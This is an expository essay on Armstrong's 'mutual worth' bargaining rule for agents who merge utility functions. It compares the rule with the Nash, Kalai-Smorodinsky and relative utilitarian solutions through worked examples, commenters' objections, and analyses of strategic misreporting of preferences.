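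The sum also treats lotteries the way a single rational agent would. An agent that satisfies the expected utility axioms never prefers a lottery to all of its possible outcomes, but the product ranks the lottery with a 5/24 chance of Plan 3 above both of the plans in it. Peitler shows that the relative utilitarian solution passes this kind of test, so randomising makes nobody strictly better or worse off, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fail it.

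Someone could object that Ana and Ben are two people, with no reason to choose like one. A lottery can be a fair compromise when no single plan is. But if they want to merge their utility functions and make all their later decisions together, as Armstrong proposes, it is more reasonable to require the merged agent to behave like an ordinary one.

Another test is whether a rule gives the same answer if the parties talk about sacrifices instead of gains. Nalebuff faced this issue when his company negotiated with a partner about 2,000 times its size. The partner could buy ingredients much more cheaply, and together they could save $5 million. The partner asked for 80 percent of the savings, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed $4 million to benefit as much as the small company would from $1 million. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the partner, giving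 up $4 million should be easy.

Measuring each side's utility from 0 to 1 removes this disagreement when the frontier is straight, because splitting the money in half then gives both sides an equal gain and an equal sacrifice. On a curved frontier, maximising the sum of scaled gains and equalising them both still pass the test of choosing the same outcome whether we count gains or sacrifices. The largest sum of scaled gains is also the smallest sum of shortfalls from utopia, and two agents with equal scaled gains are equally far from their utopias. The Nash solution fails this test, as Nalebuff shows with an example about a serving of broccoli.

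Bea wants the whole serving, but Abe is full after two thirds. Each values every bit equally until full, and neither gets any without a deal.

| Rule | Abe's share of the serving | Abe's scaled gain | Bea's scaled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Largest product | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Equal scaled gains | 2/5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If we instead apply Nash's axioms to sacrifices, Abe gets 1/3 of the serving. Nalebuff finds the ordinary Nash result unsettling too. Abe gets half because that would be his share if he wanted the whole serving, so he gets credit for a sacrifice he does not make. The sum gives him even more, for the same reason it helped the easily satisfied slug.

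Nalebuff also argues for the equal share with an example in which two people divide a scoop of broccoli and a scoop of beets. If neither likes beets, they split the broccoli, and each has a scaled gain of 1/2. If both like the two vegetables equally, each again gets 1/2. If one likes both vegetables equally and the other likes only broccoli, the first can have all the beets without taking anything the second wants, so there is more to share. The sum and the product both give the second person all the broccoli, for scaled gains of 1/2 and 1. The equal share gives the first person all the beets and a third of the broccoli, so both have 2/3.

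The extra gain exists only because their tastes differ, and neither person's taste would be enough by itself, so Nalebuff concludes that they should share it. This is a good reason to reward both, but it does not explain why their shares should be equal on this particular scale.

People in experiments have not settled on one principle either. Nalebuff reports that in a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen, participants divided tokens that were worth more to one side than to the other, and their divisions came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In one game from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, most pairs chose equal gains or something close.

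The product's main advantage is that it needs less information, because Ana and Ben do not have to agree on what full control means or which extreme plans belong on the list. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that when there are several options, the Nash solution tends to give both sides a fairly high proportion of what they could attain. Treutlein thinks it could serve as a Schelling point, an answer each agent would expect the other to choose even if they can't communicate. This depends on the rule being well known and based on plausible axioms, so the same argument would support any other rule with those qualities.

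### Scales that ignore the default

Agents who have decided to add their utilities can use a scale that does not depend on what happens without a deal. Two common scales divide each agent's utility by the range between its worst and best outcomes, or by its standard deviation.

Setting each agent's zero at its worst outcome produces the minimum-to-maximum scale, which gives Ben twice Ana's weight and selects Plan 2. The standard deviation measures how far an agent's utilities typically lie from their average. Over the five outcomes it is about 15.9 for Ana and 8.0 for Ben, so scaling by it also selects Plan 2.

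| Scale | Ana's unit | Ben's unit | Ben's weight divided by Ana's | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default to utopia, full control | 40 | 10 | 4 | Plan 3 |
| Default to restricted utopia | 25.9 | 9.67 | 2.7 | Plan 2 |
| Minimum to maximum | 44 | 22 | 2 | Plan 2 |
| Standard deviation | 15.9 | 8.0 | 1.98 | Plan 2 |

The minimum-to-maximum scale is easy to use, but it depends on bad outcomes that nobody would choose. If we add a plan that gives Ana −100 and Ben 100, Ana's range grows to 150, Ben's weight rises to 6.8 times hers, and they switch to Plan 3. The scales that start from the default do not change.

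According to Nalebuff, Kenneth Arrow in 1951 and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957 similarly criticised using 0-to-1 scales to judge social welfare, because an irrelevant baseline could determine the result. He answers that the baseline in a bargain is the disagreement point, which is relevant even if the parties never end up there. This answer works for Armstrong's zero but not for a minimum. The minimum for Ana and Ben combines her utility in Plan 4 with his in Plan 1, and no plan gives both.

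The standard deviation depends on all the outcomes, not only the two extremes. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One agent rates one outcome 1, another 0 and the other eight 0.5. A second agent rates five outcomes 1 and five 0. Both use the full range from 0 to 1, but the first agent has no influence over choices among the eight outcomes it rates 0.5, while the second has a strong preference in more than half of all comparisons. Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, about 0.22 for the first and 0.5 for the second, compensates by giving the first agent more than twice the weight of the second.

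MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) give a formal version of this idea, which Treutlein summarises. Players vote on a common utility function by each submitting one. Under strong assumptions about how little we know of the players' preferences, scaling the submitted functions to equal variance gives all players equal voting power, meaning each is equally likely to change which option comes out best. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so equalising one also equalises the other.

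Equal voting power is a reasonable aim for a vote, in which everyone accepts the result. It is less suitable for a bargain, because a party that loses from the result can refuse it, as in Treutlein's example of the player who got −1 instead of 0.

The agents also have to decide how to count the outcomes. If they list Plans 3 and 4 in 100 slightly different versions each, Ben's weight rises from about 2 to 3.8 times Ana's, and they choose a version of Plan 3, even though the extra versions give them no real new options. To avoid this, they would need to negotiate a probability for each outcome as well.

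### An agent that does not know its future partners

Armstrong's main argument for adding is that an agent would choose the sum if it did not know whom it would bargain with. Such an agent does not know how useful its decisions will be to others, or how useful their decisions will be to it. Armstrong suggests that, as a rough approximation, it can assume that it is as likely to face any situation as the same situation with the roles exchanged.

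Suppose the largest sum gives one side a scaled gain of *x* and the other *y*, while the equal share gives both *h*. An agent with an equal chance of either role expects (*x* + *y*)/2 from the largest sum and *h* from the equal share. The equal share is one of the available outcomes and its sum is 2*h*, so *x* + *y* must be at least 2*h*, and the agent expects at least as much from the largest sum. An agent with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben would expect 0.55 from Plan 3, 0.5 from Plan 2 and about 0.51 from the Nash solution.

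A commenter on the post objected that *x* and *y* are in different units, so their average is meaningless. A scaled gain of 0.1 is worth 4 units of utility to Ana and 1 to Ben. An agent that could be in either role has to convert the scaled gains back to its own utility before averaging them.

In the treasure hunt, Bob could find a third of the value alone and Alice nothing. Suppose they agree on what each object is worth. Maximising the sum of scaled gains then gives Bob the whole treasure, for a scaled gain of 1 against Alice's 0. Equalising the gains gives Alice 40 percent of the treasure and Bob 60 percent, a scaled gain of 0.4 each. By Armstrong's calculation, an agent equally likely to be either of them expects 0.5 from maximising the sum and 0.4 from equalising. But the treasure is the same size however they divide it, so such an agent expects half of it under both rules.

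The equal share can also do much better than the sum. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in a strong role, where its gap is 1, or a weak role, where its gap is 100. The frontier consists of the following three points and the lotteries between neighbouring ones, with the strong role's scaled gain first:

- (1, 0.05)
- (0.9, 0.2)
- (−1/6, 1)

The middle point has the largest sum, 1.1. The equal share is a lottery with a 5/8 chance of the middle point and a 3/8 chance of the last one, which gives each side 0.5.

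| Rule | Gain in the strong role | Gain in the weak role | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.9 | 20 | 10.45 |
| Largest product | 0.58 | 43.75 | 22.17 |
| Equal scaled gains | 0.5 | 50 | 25.25 |

The average scaled gain is still larger under the sum, at 0.55 against 0.5. But the agent's scaled gain is high when it has little at stake and low when it has a lot.

Another commenter compared the argument to the two-envelopes paradox. You hold one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. It seems that the other envelope is equally likely to contain twice as much as yours or half as much, so that switching gains you 25 percent on average. This can't be right, since the same reasoning would also favour switching back. The mistake is to use the amount in your envelope as a fixed unit, although it is the larger amount in one case and the smaller in the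 other. Armstrong similarly uses the gap as a fixed unit when he takes his average, although the gap differs between roles.

### When the argument works

Armstrong replied that an agent can meet both a situation and its mirror image at the same level of power. It might sometimes be in the weak role with a scaled gain of 0.9, and sometimes in the strong role with only 0.2. If the gap is the same in both situations, it multiplies *x*, *y* and *h* alike, so the comparison between *x* + *y* and 2*h* is valid again.

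In the example, suppose the agent is equally likely to have a gap of 1 or 100 and, with either gap, equally likely to get 0.9 or 0.2 of that gap under the sum. Its average gain is (0.9 + 0.2 + 90 + 20)/4, or about 27.8. The equal share still gives 25.25, so the sum is now better.

The probabilities need not be equal, but they have to be fairly close. If the mirror image comes up with probability *p* at each level of power, the sum does better only when *p* is above about 0.43. Below that, the agent too often gets 0.2 when its gap is 100.

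The critic answered that this assumes much more than Armstrong's post did. An agent will plausibly be stronger than its partner sometimes and weaker at other times. But Armstrong's reply also requires that, with power held fixed, the weaker party is about as likely to come out ahead as the stronger one, which the critic thought almost certainly false. In the treasure hunt, for example, Bob gets everything unless Alice's tastes differ enough from his.

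Armstrong defended the assumption by noting that trades vary widely. An agent able to produce ten million goods might meet a partner who wants only one of them and offers only one other good. The shape of the frontier then depends on how each values and produces those two goods, and little on the agent's overall power. He conceded that a rigorous argument would need a probability distribution over unknown partners' utilities, and that specific counterexamples are easy to find.

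In one such example, from the comments, Alice has 10 units of a resource and is equally likely to meet Carol, who has 10.1, or Dave, who has 0.1. All three care only about how many units they have. Under the sum, Alice loses all 10 units to Carol or gains 0.1 from Dave, for an average loss of 4.95. The equal share and the Nash solution transfer nothing. Armstrong agreed that Alice would prefer either of those rules, but said he had assumed maximum ignorance. An agent that knows more about its future partners can look for the rule that suits it best.

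Most agents know something about where they stand, as another commenter noted. The New Republic knows it is stronger than nearly anyone it could meet, and the slug has reason to expect the opposite. In the example with gaps of 1 and 100, an agent that expects the strong role prefers the sum, which gives it 0.9 instead of 0.5. An agent that expects the weak role prefers the equal share, which gives it 50 instead of 20, so the argument from ignorance does not give the two agents a reason to agree.

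Pivato proves a more careful version, in which a society chooses one rule for an endless random sequence of bargains and each person is equally likely to take any role in each bargain. If the bargains come from a certain class of probability distributions, everyone prefers the relative utilitarian solution to any other rule that does not depend on the units of utility. A sequence that only repeated the example with gaps of 1 and 100 must lie outside this class, because the equal share does not depend on the units either and does better in that example.

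Maximising the sum of the scaled gains gives the highest average gain if, for instance, the size of an agent's gap is independent of the rest of the bargain. An agent's average gain is then its average gap times its average scaled gain, and maximising the sum maximises the average scaled gain. In the example, the gap is not independent, because the role with the wide gap also gets the smaller scaled gain.

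Pivato also shows that people who are equally likely to take each role would prefer adding the original, unscaled utilities to any other rule. If we allow only outcomes that leave nobody below the default, that rule gives an average of 43.75 in the example, because the weak role gets 87.5 and the strong role gets 0. But the parties to a real bargain can use it only if they already know how their units of utility compare.

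## When a party loses or one party takes everything

The mutual worth solution can leave an agent worse off than it would be with no deal. *Gains from trade* gives the example of an outcome with scaled gains of 1/2 and −1/4, which the agents choose if no other outcome has a sum above 1/4. Armstrong later made this explicit by calling an outcome admissible if its sum is higher than the default's. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, an admissible outcome must be better than the default for both agents.

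With restricted utopia points, two agents who can use lotteries never need to accept such a loss. The gaps below therefore assume full control.

### How much an agent can lose

Let *x* and *y* be two agents' scaled gains in the chosen outcome. Since neither can be above 1 and their sum can't be below 0, two results follow:

- Since *x* + *y* is at least 0, *y* is at least −*x*, which is at least −1. An agent therefore never loses more utility than its own gap.
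- If *x* + *y* is above 1, then *y* is greater than 1 − *x*, which is at least 0. The same reasoning applies to *x*, so both agents gain.

Finding any outcome with a sum above 1 is enough to rule out a loss, because the chosen outcome's sum is at least as large. One such outcome is any that gives each agent more than half the gap between its default and utopia utilities. A sum between 0 and 1 doesn't show whether an agent loses, since gains of 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 0.6, and so do gains of 0.9 and −0.3.

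Armstrong expects losses to be rare. If we plot the agents' scaled gains, the chosen outcome must lie in a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). He imagines a few random outcomes scattered in this triangle and thinks the one with the largest sum will very likely benefit both agents. Both gain in half of the triangle's area, and the sum is above 1 in a quarter of it. If outcomes fall evenly and independently, the one with the largest sum benefits both agents about 82 percent of the time with three outcomes and 99 percent with ten.

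A commenter replied that real outcomes are not evenly distributed. Bad ideas and lopsided divisions are easy to find, while outcomes that are very good for both sides are rare. These very good outcomes also tend to cluster, so a negotiation has either many of them or none, and listing more outcomes may not help. The commenter tried several cases and found sums above 1 unlikely unless the agents define what they are negotiating over very narrowly and gain a lot relative to the amounts they trade.

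A narrow definition helps in the case of Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units to spend. If each utopia point assumes full control over the other's units, the mutual worth solution leaves Bob with a utility of 2.24, below his default of 3.16. Suppose instead that each of them makes only 2 units available to the bargain. Control over Bob's 2 units would raise Alice's utility from 10 to 12, and control over Alice's would raise Bob's from 3.16 to 5.16, so the gap between default and utopia is 2 for both. The sum of their scaled gains is largest when Bob spends his 2 units on Alice's aims and Alice spends half a unit on his. Alice then gets 11.5 and Bob about 3.45, so both gain, even though the sum is only about 0.89.

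### Why the limit does little for the weaker party

The most utility an agent can lose depends on its gap, not on what it owns. If the New Republic can gain only one leaf from the slug, it can lose at most as much utility as that leaf would bring. A commenter pointed out that it may not be able to lose even one leaf. If each extra leaf is worth less to the Republic than the one before, losing a leaf lowers its utility by more than gaining one would raise it, so the loss would exceed its gap.

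The slug could gain a million leaves, so losing its only leaf is a scaled loss of 0.000001. The limit would protect the leaf only if the slug valued it more than everything the Republic could provide. Armstrong acknowledges that weaker parties risk larger losses but says they can also win more.

Another exchange under the post tested the limit with money. Alice has $1,000, Bob has $1,100, and all they can do is give money to each other. If every dollar is worth the same to each of them, Bob gets all $2,100. The commenter claimed that no pair of utility functions would give Alice everything, but Armstrong found one:

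| Money the agent ends up with | Alice's scaled gain | Bob's scaled gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −0.5 |
| What the agent started with | 0 | 0 |
| All $2,100 | 1 | 1 |

The scaled utilities sum to 0.5 if Alice gets everything and to 0 if Bob does. When Alice gets everything, Bob loses his first $1,100, which is more than the next $1,000 he could have gained but worth only half as much to him.

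If every dollar is worth the same to Bob, he can't lose more than $1,000, because that is the most he could gain. Alice can still take almost that much from him. In Armstrong's example, she would be devastated to have less than $1,000, doesn't care about extra money until she has $1,999.99, and reaches her utopia at that point. The rule gives her $1,999.99 and leaves Bob with $100.01.

When two agents own different amounts of the same resource and value every unit equally, the richer one is sure to keep the difference between their holdings, but the poorer one is not sure to keep anything.

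One commenter thought it realistic that a weak party would end up worse off after meeting a powerful one. This happens when the powerful party can take what it wants, but in that case the slug's default should not include the leaf. If the slug would keep its leaf without a deal, it can refuse any deal that would leave it worse off.

### When trade creates nothing

An agent can lose even when there is nothing to gain from trade. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob each own 1 unit, and Bob has no use for more than 1.9. The total is fixed at 2 units and neither cares what the other has, so every transfer hurts someone. The rule still moves 0.9 units from Alice to Bob, which gives scaled gains of −0.9 for Alice and 1 for Bob.

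Bob needs only 0.9 extra units to reach his utopia, however little he values them, while Alice needs a whole unit to reach hers. If Bob could use 0.99 more units, he would get all 0.99, but if he could use exactly 1 more, giving it to him would only tie with the default.

The result can also depend on a tiny difference in wealth. Suppose Alice has 1.01 units, Carol has 1, and each values every unit equally. The gap between Alice's default and utopia points is slightly narrower than Carol's, so Alice gets all 2.01 units. If Carol had started with 1.02 units instead, she would have received everything.

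When each agent values every unit equally, the frontier is a straight line, and each step along it changes the sum by the same amount. If moving towards Alice's end raises the sum, the agents end up there. If it lowers the sum, they end up at Carol's end. They can stop in between only if every point gives the same sum. A commenter identified this as the fundamental theorem of linear programming, a general result about maximising a weighted sum within straight boundaries.

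Making trade productive does not solve the problem if the frontier stays straight. Suppose Alice and Carol can produce 3 units together, instead of the 2.01 they have separately. The gaps are now 1.99 for Alice and 2 for Carol, so Alice gets all 3 units. Carol loses everything, although there was enough for each to gain almost half a unit.

Diminishing returns make the frontier curve. The next table compares results when an agent's utility equals its number of units and when it equals the square root of that number. Trade creates nothing in these cases. Each pair lists Alice's units first.

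| Units before the deal | Utility equals units | Utility equals square root of units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 and 1 | 2.01 and 0 | 1.017 and 0.993 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 2.52 and 0.48 |
| 100 and 1 | 101 and 0 | 100.997 and 0.003 |

With the square root, a small difference in wealth has only a small effect. But when Alice is much richer, Carol's gap is so much wider that she still loses almost everything.

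### Gifts that an agent should refuse

Sudden reversals make some gifts harmful, as in the earlier case of 5.1 and 5 units. Even a large gift can be harmful. Suppose someone offers 100 units to Alice, who has 1.01, and 100.02 to Carol, who has 1. If Alice accepts, Carol becomes slightly richer than her and gets all 202.03 units. If Alice refuses, she gets all 2.01. She should therefore refuse, even though the gift would multiply what each of them holds before the bargain by about 100.

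Setting the default before the offer arrives gives Alice a reason to accept. The gift is then part of the joint plan. The gaps are 201.02 for Alice and 201.03 for Carol, so Alice gets everything. This stops the agents from wasting the gift, but Carol still loses her only unit.

Reversals could also affect whom agents choose to meet. A critic of the proposal expected that if the rule were enforced, people would spend a growing share of their resources on finding partners who would have to give them things. In the simple case of equally valuable units, Alice would look for anyone slightly poorer than herself and avoid anyone slightly richer.

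### All or nothing without a loss

The relative utilitarian solution never leaves anyone below the default, but it can give one party all the gains. Peitler considers two people who divide a dollar, value every cent equally and get nothing without a deal. Each person's default and utopia point are one dollar apart, so their scaled utilities add up to 1 however they divide the full dollar, even if one person gets all of it.

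Now suppose they could invest the dollar in a risky technology that gives the second person a dollar for certain and the first person a dollar with some probability. Peitler uses this example to test whether a rule is continuous, but it also shows how a small change can break a tie. If the probability is 1 percent, investing gives a sum of 1.01, more than any division of the dollar. If the pair would have broken the tie with an even split, they go from 50 cents each to an expected 1 cent for the first person and a full dollar for the second. If lotteries are allowed, the Nash solution would give them expected payoffs of about 50 and 50.5 cents.

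Peitler accepts that one-sided results can be fair. He notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5 percent of cases. This comparison is limited, because an arbitrator often has to decide who is right, whereas neither person in the dollar example has a better claim.

One-sided results are also hard to reach through negotiation. Suppose a bargaining game has one equilibrium in which the first person gets the whole dollar and another in which the second person does. If each person plays the strategy from the equilibrium that favours them, neither can get more than nothing by switching, so no deal is also an equilibrium. Peitler uses this to prove that no game can have exactly the relative utilitarian outcomes as its equilibria in every two-person problem. His own protocol leaves out the outcomes in which someone gains nothing.

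### Whether straight frontiers are rare

Armstrong replied that the worst cases arise only if both agents value each unit of every resource equally, and real agents don't. Most goods have diminishing returns, so he expects any straight stretches of a real frontier to be short. He also expects large gains from trade, since agents differ in what they want and what they can produce.

His critic answered that preferences are roughly linear when stakes are small. Suppose Alice and Carol each have $10,000, with utility equal to the square root of their wealth. Alice puts $10.10 on the table and Carol puts $10. A transfer of $10 changes the value of an extra dollar by only about 0.05 percent for each of them, while their gaps differ by about 1 percent. Diminishing returns are too weak to stop the transfer, so Alice gets everything on the table.

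The critic also argued that when goods are easy to exchange for one another, people value them in similar proportions, so nobody has a much better use for a particular good than anyone else, and dividing the goods is close to dividing money. The critic's example of an interaction without large gains from trade was their most common one, passing other people in the street without either handing over a wallet. Each would gain from controlling the other, but they have little to trade.

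Armstrong answered that the agents merge their utilities for all their future dealings, and that people who share an economy have many dealings with each other, even if only indirect ones. This raises the stakes and makes the frontier more curved. But it also puts everything the agents own into the deal, which is how Carol lost nearly all of her single unit to Alice, who had 100. Limiting the deal's scope protects what Carol owns but makes the frontier straighter.

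Armstrong and a commenter also disagreed about whether ending up at one end of the frontier is bad. The commenter preferred the Nash solution because it usually picks a point in the middle. Armstrong replied that utility already accounts for attitudes to risk, so the middle is no better than an equal chance of either end. The commenter pointed out that if the line crosses the region where both agents gain, stopping at an end can leave one of them worse off. An agent that knows which end the rule will select also does not have an equal chance of either.

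### Allowing only mutual gains

Armstrong's remaining reply was that the agents can apply the rule only to outcomes that leave both better off than the default. If we also let them keep the default, neither gives anything up when trade creates no gains.

The reversals persist when trade creates a surplus. If Alice and Carol can produce 3 units together, a rule that leaves nobody below the default gives Alice 2 units and Carol 1. Alice gets the entire surplus because she started with 0.01 more than Carol. If Carol had started with 1.02, she would have received 1.99 and Alice 1.01. With the original holdings, the Nash solution splits the surplus equally, so Alice gets 1.505 units and Carol 1.495.

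Armstrong prefers the unrestricted rule because he expects an agent that accepts losses to gain more than it loses on average. Pivato's proof about average gains does not support this preference, because his rule already excludes outcomes that leave someone below the default.

### Treutlein's objection

Treutlein rejects Armstrong's solution as a model for cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate. He requires a compromise to give every participant a positive expected gain, since a rational agent would otherwise stay out. He applies this even to agents who choose their policy before learning their own situation, because they still have some beliefs about what they will face and must expect to gain given those beliefs.

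Treutlein's worked example of a harmful compromise scales utilities by variance, and it doesn't work on Armstrong's scale. The player who loses already has its best outcome at the default, so the gap between its default and utopia points is zero and its weight is undefined. In an appendix on Armstrong's solution, Treutlein instead cites the comments under the post for the claim that scaling by these points can also leave someone worse off. His own example of Alice and Bob, with 10 and 5 units, confirms the claim. Armstrong had conceded this possibility from the start, so they disagree about whether agents should accept it.

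In the appendix, Treutlein also answers the argument from average gains by pointing out that the Nash solution can take uncertainty into account if the agents bargain once over everything they might face. Suppose two agents expect equal numbers of two kinds of deal, one with scaled gains of 1/2 and −1/4 and the other with −1/4 and 1/2, and their gaps are always the same. Accepting both kinds gives each agent an average gain of 1/8. The Nash solution would also select this policy, so the agents don't need Armstrong's rule to benefit from occasional losses.

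The two rules give different results if 80 percent of the deals favour the first agent. Under Armstrong's rule, the agents still accept every deal, so the first gains 0.35 on average and the second loses 0.1. Under the Nash solution, they accept all the deals that favour the second agent but only about 31 percent of the others. The first agent then gains 0.075 on average and the second gains 0.0375, so both have a reason to take part.

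### Checks on a result

Before agents act on a mutual worth solution, they can check it as follows:

1. Calculate each agent's gain over the default as well as the sum. With two agents, a sum above 1 means that both gain. If an agent loses, find out whether it could refuse.
2. Compare any loss with what the agent has. The slug's scaled loss of 0.000001 is its only leaf.
3. Change the default and utopia points by as much as they could plausibly be wrong. Ana and Ben keep Plan 3 as long as the ratio of their weights is between 3 and 12, and theirs is 4. In the case of 1.01 and 1 units, an error of 2 percent in Carol's holding reverses the result.
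4. Add a benefit for every agent to the default and repeat the calculation. If someone ends up worse off, that agent has a reason to refuse gifts, and the agents should agree on an earlier date for the default.
5. Repeat the calculation using only outcomes that leave nobody below the default. If one agent still gets nearly all the gains, compare the result with the Nash solution.
6. If an agent is supposed to accept a loss because of later gains, list the partners it expects to meet and calculate its average gain in its own unscaled utility. Do this for each agent separately, since a policy that pays off for the New Republic may not pay off for the slug.

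## False reports and altered preferences

So far, Ana and Ben have reported their preferences truthfully. But Armstrong's scale gives more weight to the agent with the smaller gap between default and utopia, so each has a reason to claim to be easily satisfied.

Suppose Ana reports that Plan 1 is worth 30 to her, the same as Plan 2, when it is really worth 50. Her gap then appears to be 20 instead of 40, and Ben's weight falls from 4 times hers to twice hers. The sum is now 1.5 for Plan 2 and 1.3 for Plan 3, so they choose Plan 2, and Ana gets 30 instead of 18. A smaller lie would also work, because any reported value below 40 brings the ratio of Ben's weight to hers below the threshold of 3.

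This lie is hard to catch because it concerns a plan that nobody will carry out. Ana also needs to know little about Ben to tell it. Understating Plan 1 raises her weight without changing her other reports, so the choice among the other plans can only move in her favour. The lie can hurt her only if Plan 1 would otherwise have won.

The slug can use the same trick. When the New Republic has 1,000,000 leaves and the slug has 1, the slug loses its leaf if it reports honestly. If it claims to be full after 1.99 leaves, the gap between its default and utopia points appears to be 0.99, and the rule gives it another 0.99 of a leaf.

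### Forcing any admissible plan

In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong shows that if one agent knows everyone's preferences and the other reports honestly, the first can lie to make the mutual worth, Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution choose any admissible outcome that is a single plan and not a lottery. An outcome is admissible under mutual worth if it has a positive sum, and under the other two rules if both agents gain.

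Armstrong proves this by having the liar lower its reported utility for every other admissible plan until none of those plans is admissible. Under the mutual worth solution, Plans 2, 3 and 4 are admissible for Ana and Ben. Ana likes Plan 2 best of these, so she reports −30 for Plan 3 and −40 for Plan 4. Ben likes Plan 4 best, so he reports 94 for Plan 2 and 97 for Plan 3.

| Plan | Sum if only Ana lies | Sum if only Ben lies | Sum if both lie |
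|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Plan 2 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Plan 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Plan 4 | −0.25 | 0.9 | −0.25 |

Lowering a report can also change the scale by changing the liar's utopia point. To force Plan 3, for example, Ben would have to lower Plan 4, his real utopia. Armstrong's solution is for the liar to raise the reported value of some option the other agent hates to that of the original utopia. The gap between default and utopia then stays the same, and the raised option is not admissible as long as the other agent's scaled loss from it is at least 1.

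Ana doesn't hate any plan on the list that much, but Ben can instead let Plan 3 become his reported utopia, with a scaled gain of 1, and rate the other plans even lower. But a liar who wants its favourite admissible plan under the mutual worth solution does not need this step. If its real utopia is admissible, it forces that plan, and if not, the other agent already hates that utopia enough, as Ben hates Plan 1.

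Manipulating the other two rules takes more elaborate lies. The next table uses full-control utopia points and shows reports Ben could make if Ana is honest and lotteries are allowed.

| Rule | Ben's utility if honest | Ben's reports for Plans 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Ben's utility if he lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual worth | 109 | 88, 94, 97, 110 | 110 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 105 | 80, 93, 102, 110 | 109 |
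| Nash | 105.8 | 70, 95, 109, 110 | 109 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires equal scaled gains, so Ben reports Plan 3 as 102, which gives him a scaled gain of 0.2, the same as Ana's. Under the Nash solution, reporting 99 for Plan 2 would make it inadmissible, but a lottery between Plans 2 and 3 would still have a larger product than Plan 3, so Ben has to report 95.5 or less for Plan 2. Armstrong considers the result most damaging for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives up some total gain for fairness and still leaves the honest party with barely more than the default.

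If both agents lie in this way, they usually end up with no deal, as in the last column of the first table. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where one outcome is better for both agents than all the others. He leaves open whether repeated lying and counter-lying would stabilize.

Extreme reports work like take-it-or-leave-it demands. Ana can report losses from Plans 3 and 4 so large that nothing Ben reports could make those plans admissible. Ben then does best to accept Plan 2, which gives him 105 instead of 100. Ben can similarly demand Plan 3, which gives Ana 18 instead of 10. Either result can be stable, but Plan 3 is stable only if Ana overstates her dislike of Plan 4, because otherwise Ben would demand Plan 4 instead.

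These demands are riskier than claiming to be easily satisfied. If Ana is wrong about Ben and Plan 2 is worth only 94 to him, her report leaves no admissible plan and she gets 10. If she had instead understated only Plan 1, they would have chosen Plan 3 and she would have got 18.

In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong (2014) extends the result to every rule that uses only the default point and the two utility functions. He now calls an outcome admissible if the honest agent would reach it with some possible partner. A liar who knows the honest agent's preferences can claim to be that partner. Under the mutual worth solution, the admissible outcomes include some in which the honest agent loses almost as much as it could have gained, so allowing such losses makes the rule more vulnerable to liars.

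### When everyone misreports

When agents divide goods, strategic reporting can lead to a moderate result. In the broccoli example, Abe is full after two thirds of the serving and Bea wants it all. If both report honestly, maximizing the sum of scaled gains gives Abe two thirds. But if Bea claims to be full after 0.6, she gets 0.6 and Abe gets 0.4. Abe can then claim to need slightly less than Bea, and so on.

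This stops when both claim to be full after half. Anyone who then claims to need less gets less, and anyone who claims to need more still gets half. Abe loses the advantage of being easily satisfied, because Bea can pretend to be just as easy to satisfy.

Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves a result of this kind for any number of agents and goods. The agents report utility functions with no increasing returns, and the relative utilitarian solution divides the goods. One equilibrium has the same outcome as a market in which everyone has an equal budget and buys according to their true preferences. Sobel also gives conditions under which agents who do not randomise can reach only such market outcomes.

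His earlier paper, *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), has a similar result for two agents and a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The sum, the product and the equal share divide the broccoli differently when Abe and Bea report honestly, but an even split is an equilibrium under all three when they report strategically.

Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, Abe and Bea both falsely claim to want the whole serving. Ana would also exaggerate her utopia point if the rule equalised scaled gains. By reporting 90 for Plan 1 instead of 50, she would get about 32 instead of 30.

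Sobel's results do not cover Ana and Ben's extreme reports about a short list of plans. They also concern goods that the agents divide between them, so they do not show that the slug and the Republic would end up equal when each already has its own leaves.

### Changing preferences instead of lying

The commenter who raised the case of the indifferent slug suggested that an agent could also change what it actually wants. If Ana came to value Plan 1 no more than Plan 2, she would get the same 30 that she gets by lying. Inspecting her preferences would not expose her, because her report would be true.

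Whether the change benefits Ana depends on which preferences we use to judge it. By her original preferences, she gains 12 from the bargain but may later turn down something she used to want. For example, someone might offer to compensate Ben for carrying out Plan 1, in a deal that would lower Ana's utility by 1. With her original preferences, Ana would accept and end up with 49. After the change, she would refuse, because Plan 1 would be worth only 29 to her after that loss, less than the 30 from Plan 2.

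If the probability of this offer is *p*, keeping her preferences gives her an average of 18 + 31*p*, and changing them gives her 30. The change is worthwhile by her original standards only if *p* is below about 39 percent. A successful lie is better by those standards, because she gets Plan 2 and can still accept the offer.

The effect also depends on how an agent's preferences change. As with the slug, an agent can get something from its partner by becoming easy to satisfy, while caring less about every gain only protects what it already has.

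Agents could agree to use the preferences they had at an earlier date, just as they could set the default before a gift arrives. But they would need evidence of those earlier preferences, and an agent that expected such a bargain could have changed its preferences before that date.

### Ways to limit lying

Some rules give agents no reason to lie. Armstrong's example is the random dictator lottery, used here as the rule itself rather than as a default. Ana's report matters only if the lottery picks her, and then she does best by telling the truth. But if each agent is equally likely to be picked, Ana expects 28 and Ben 99. Both would do better with Plan 2, and Ben would do better even working alone. Armstrong suspects that only variants of this rule are safe from lying. If so, agents would have to give up much of the gains from trade to prevent it.

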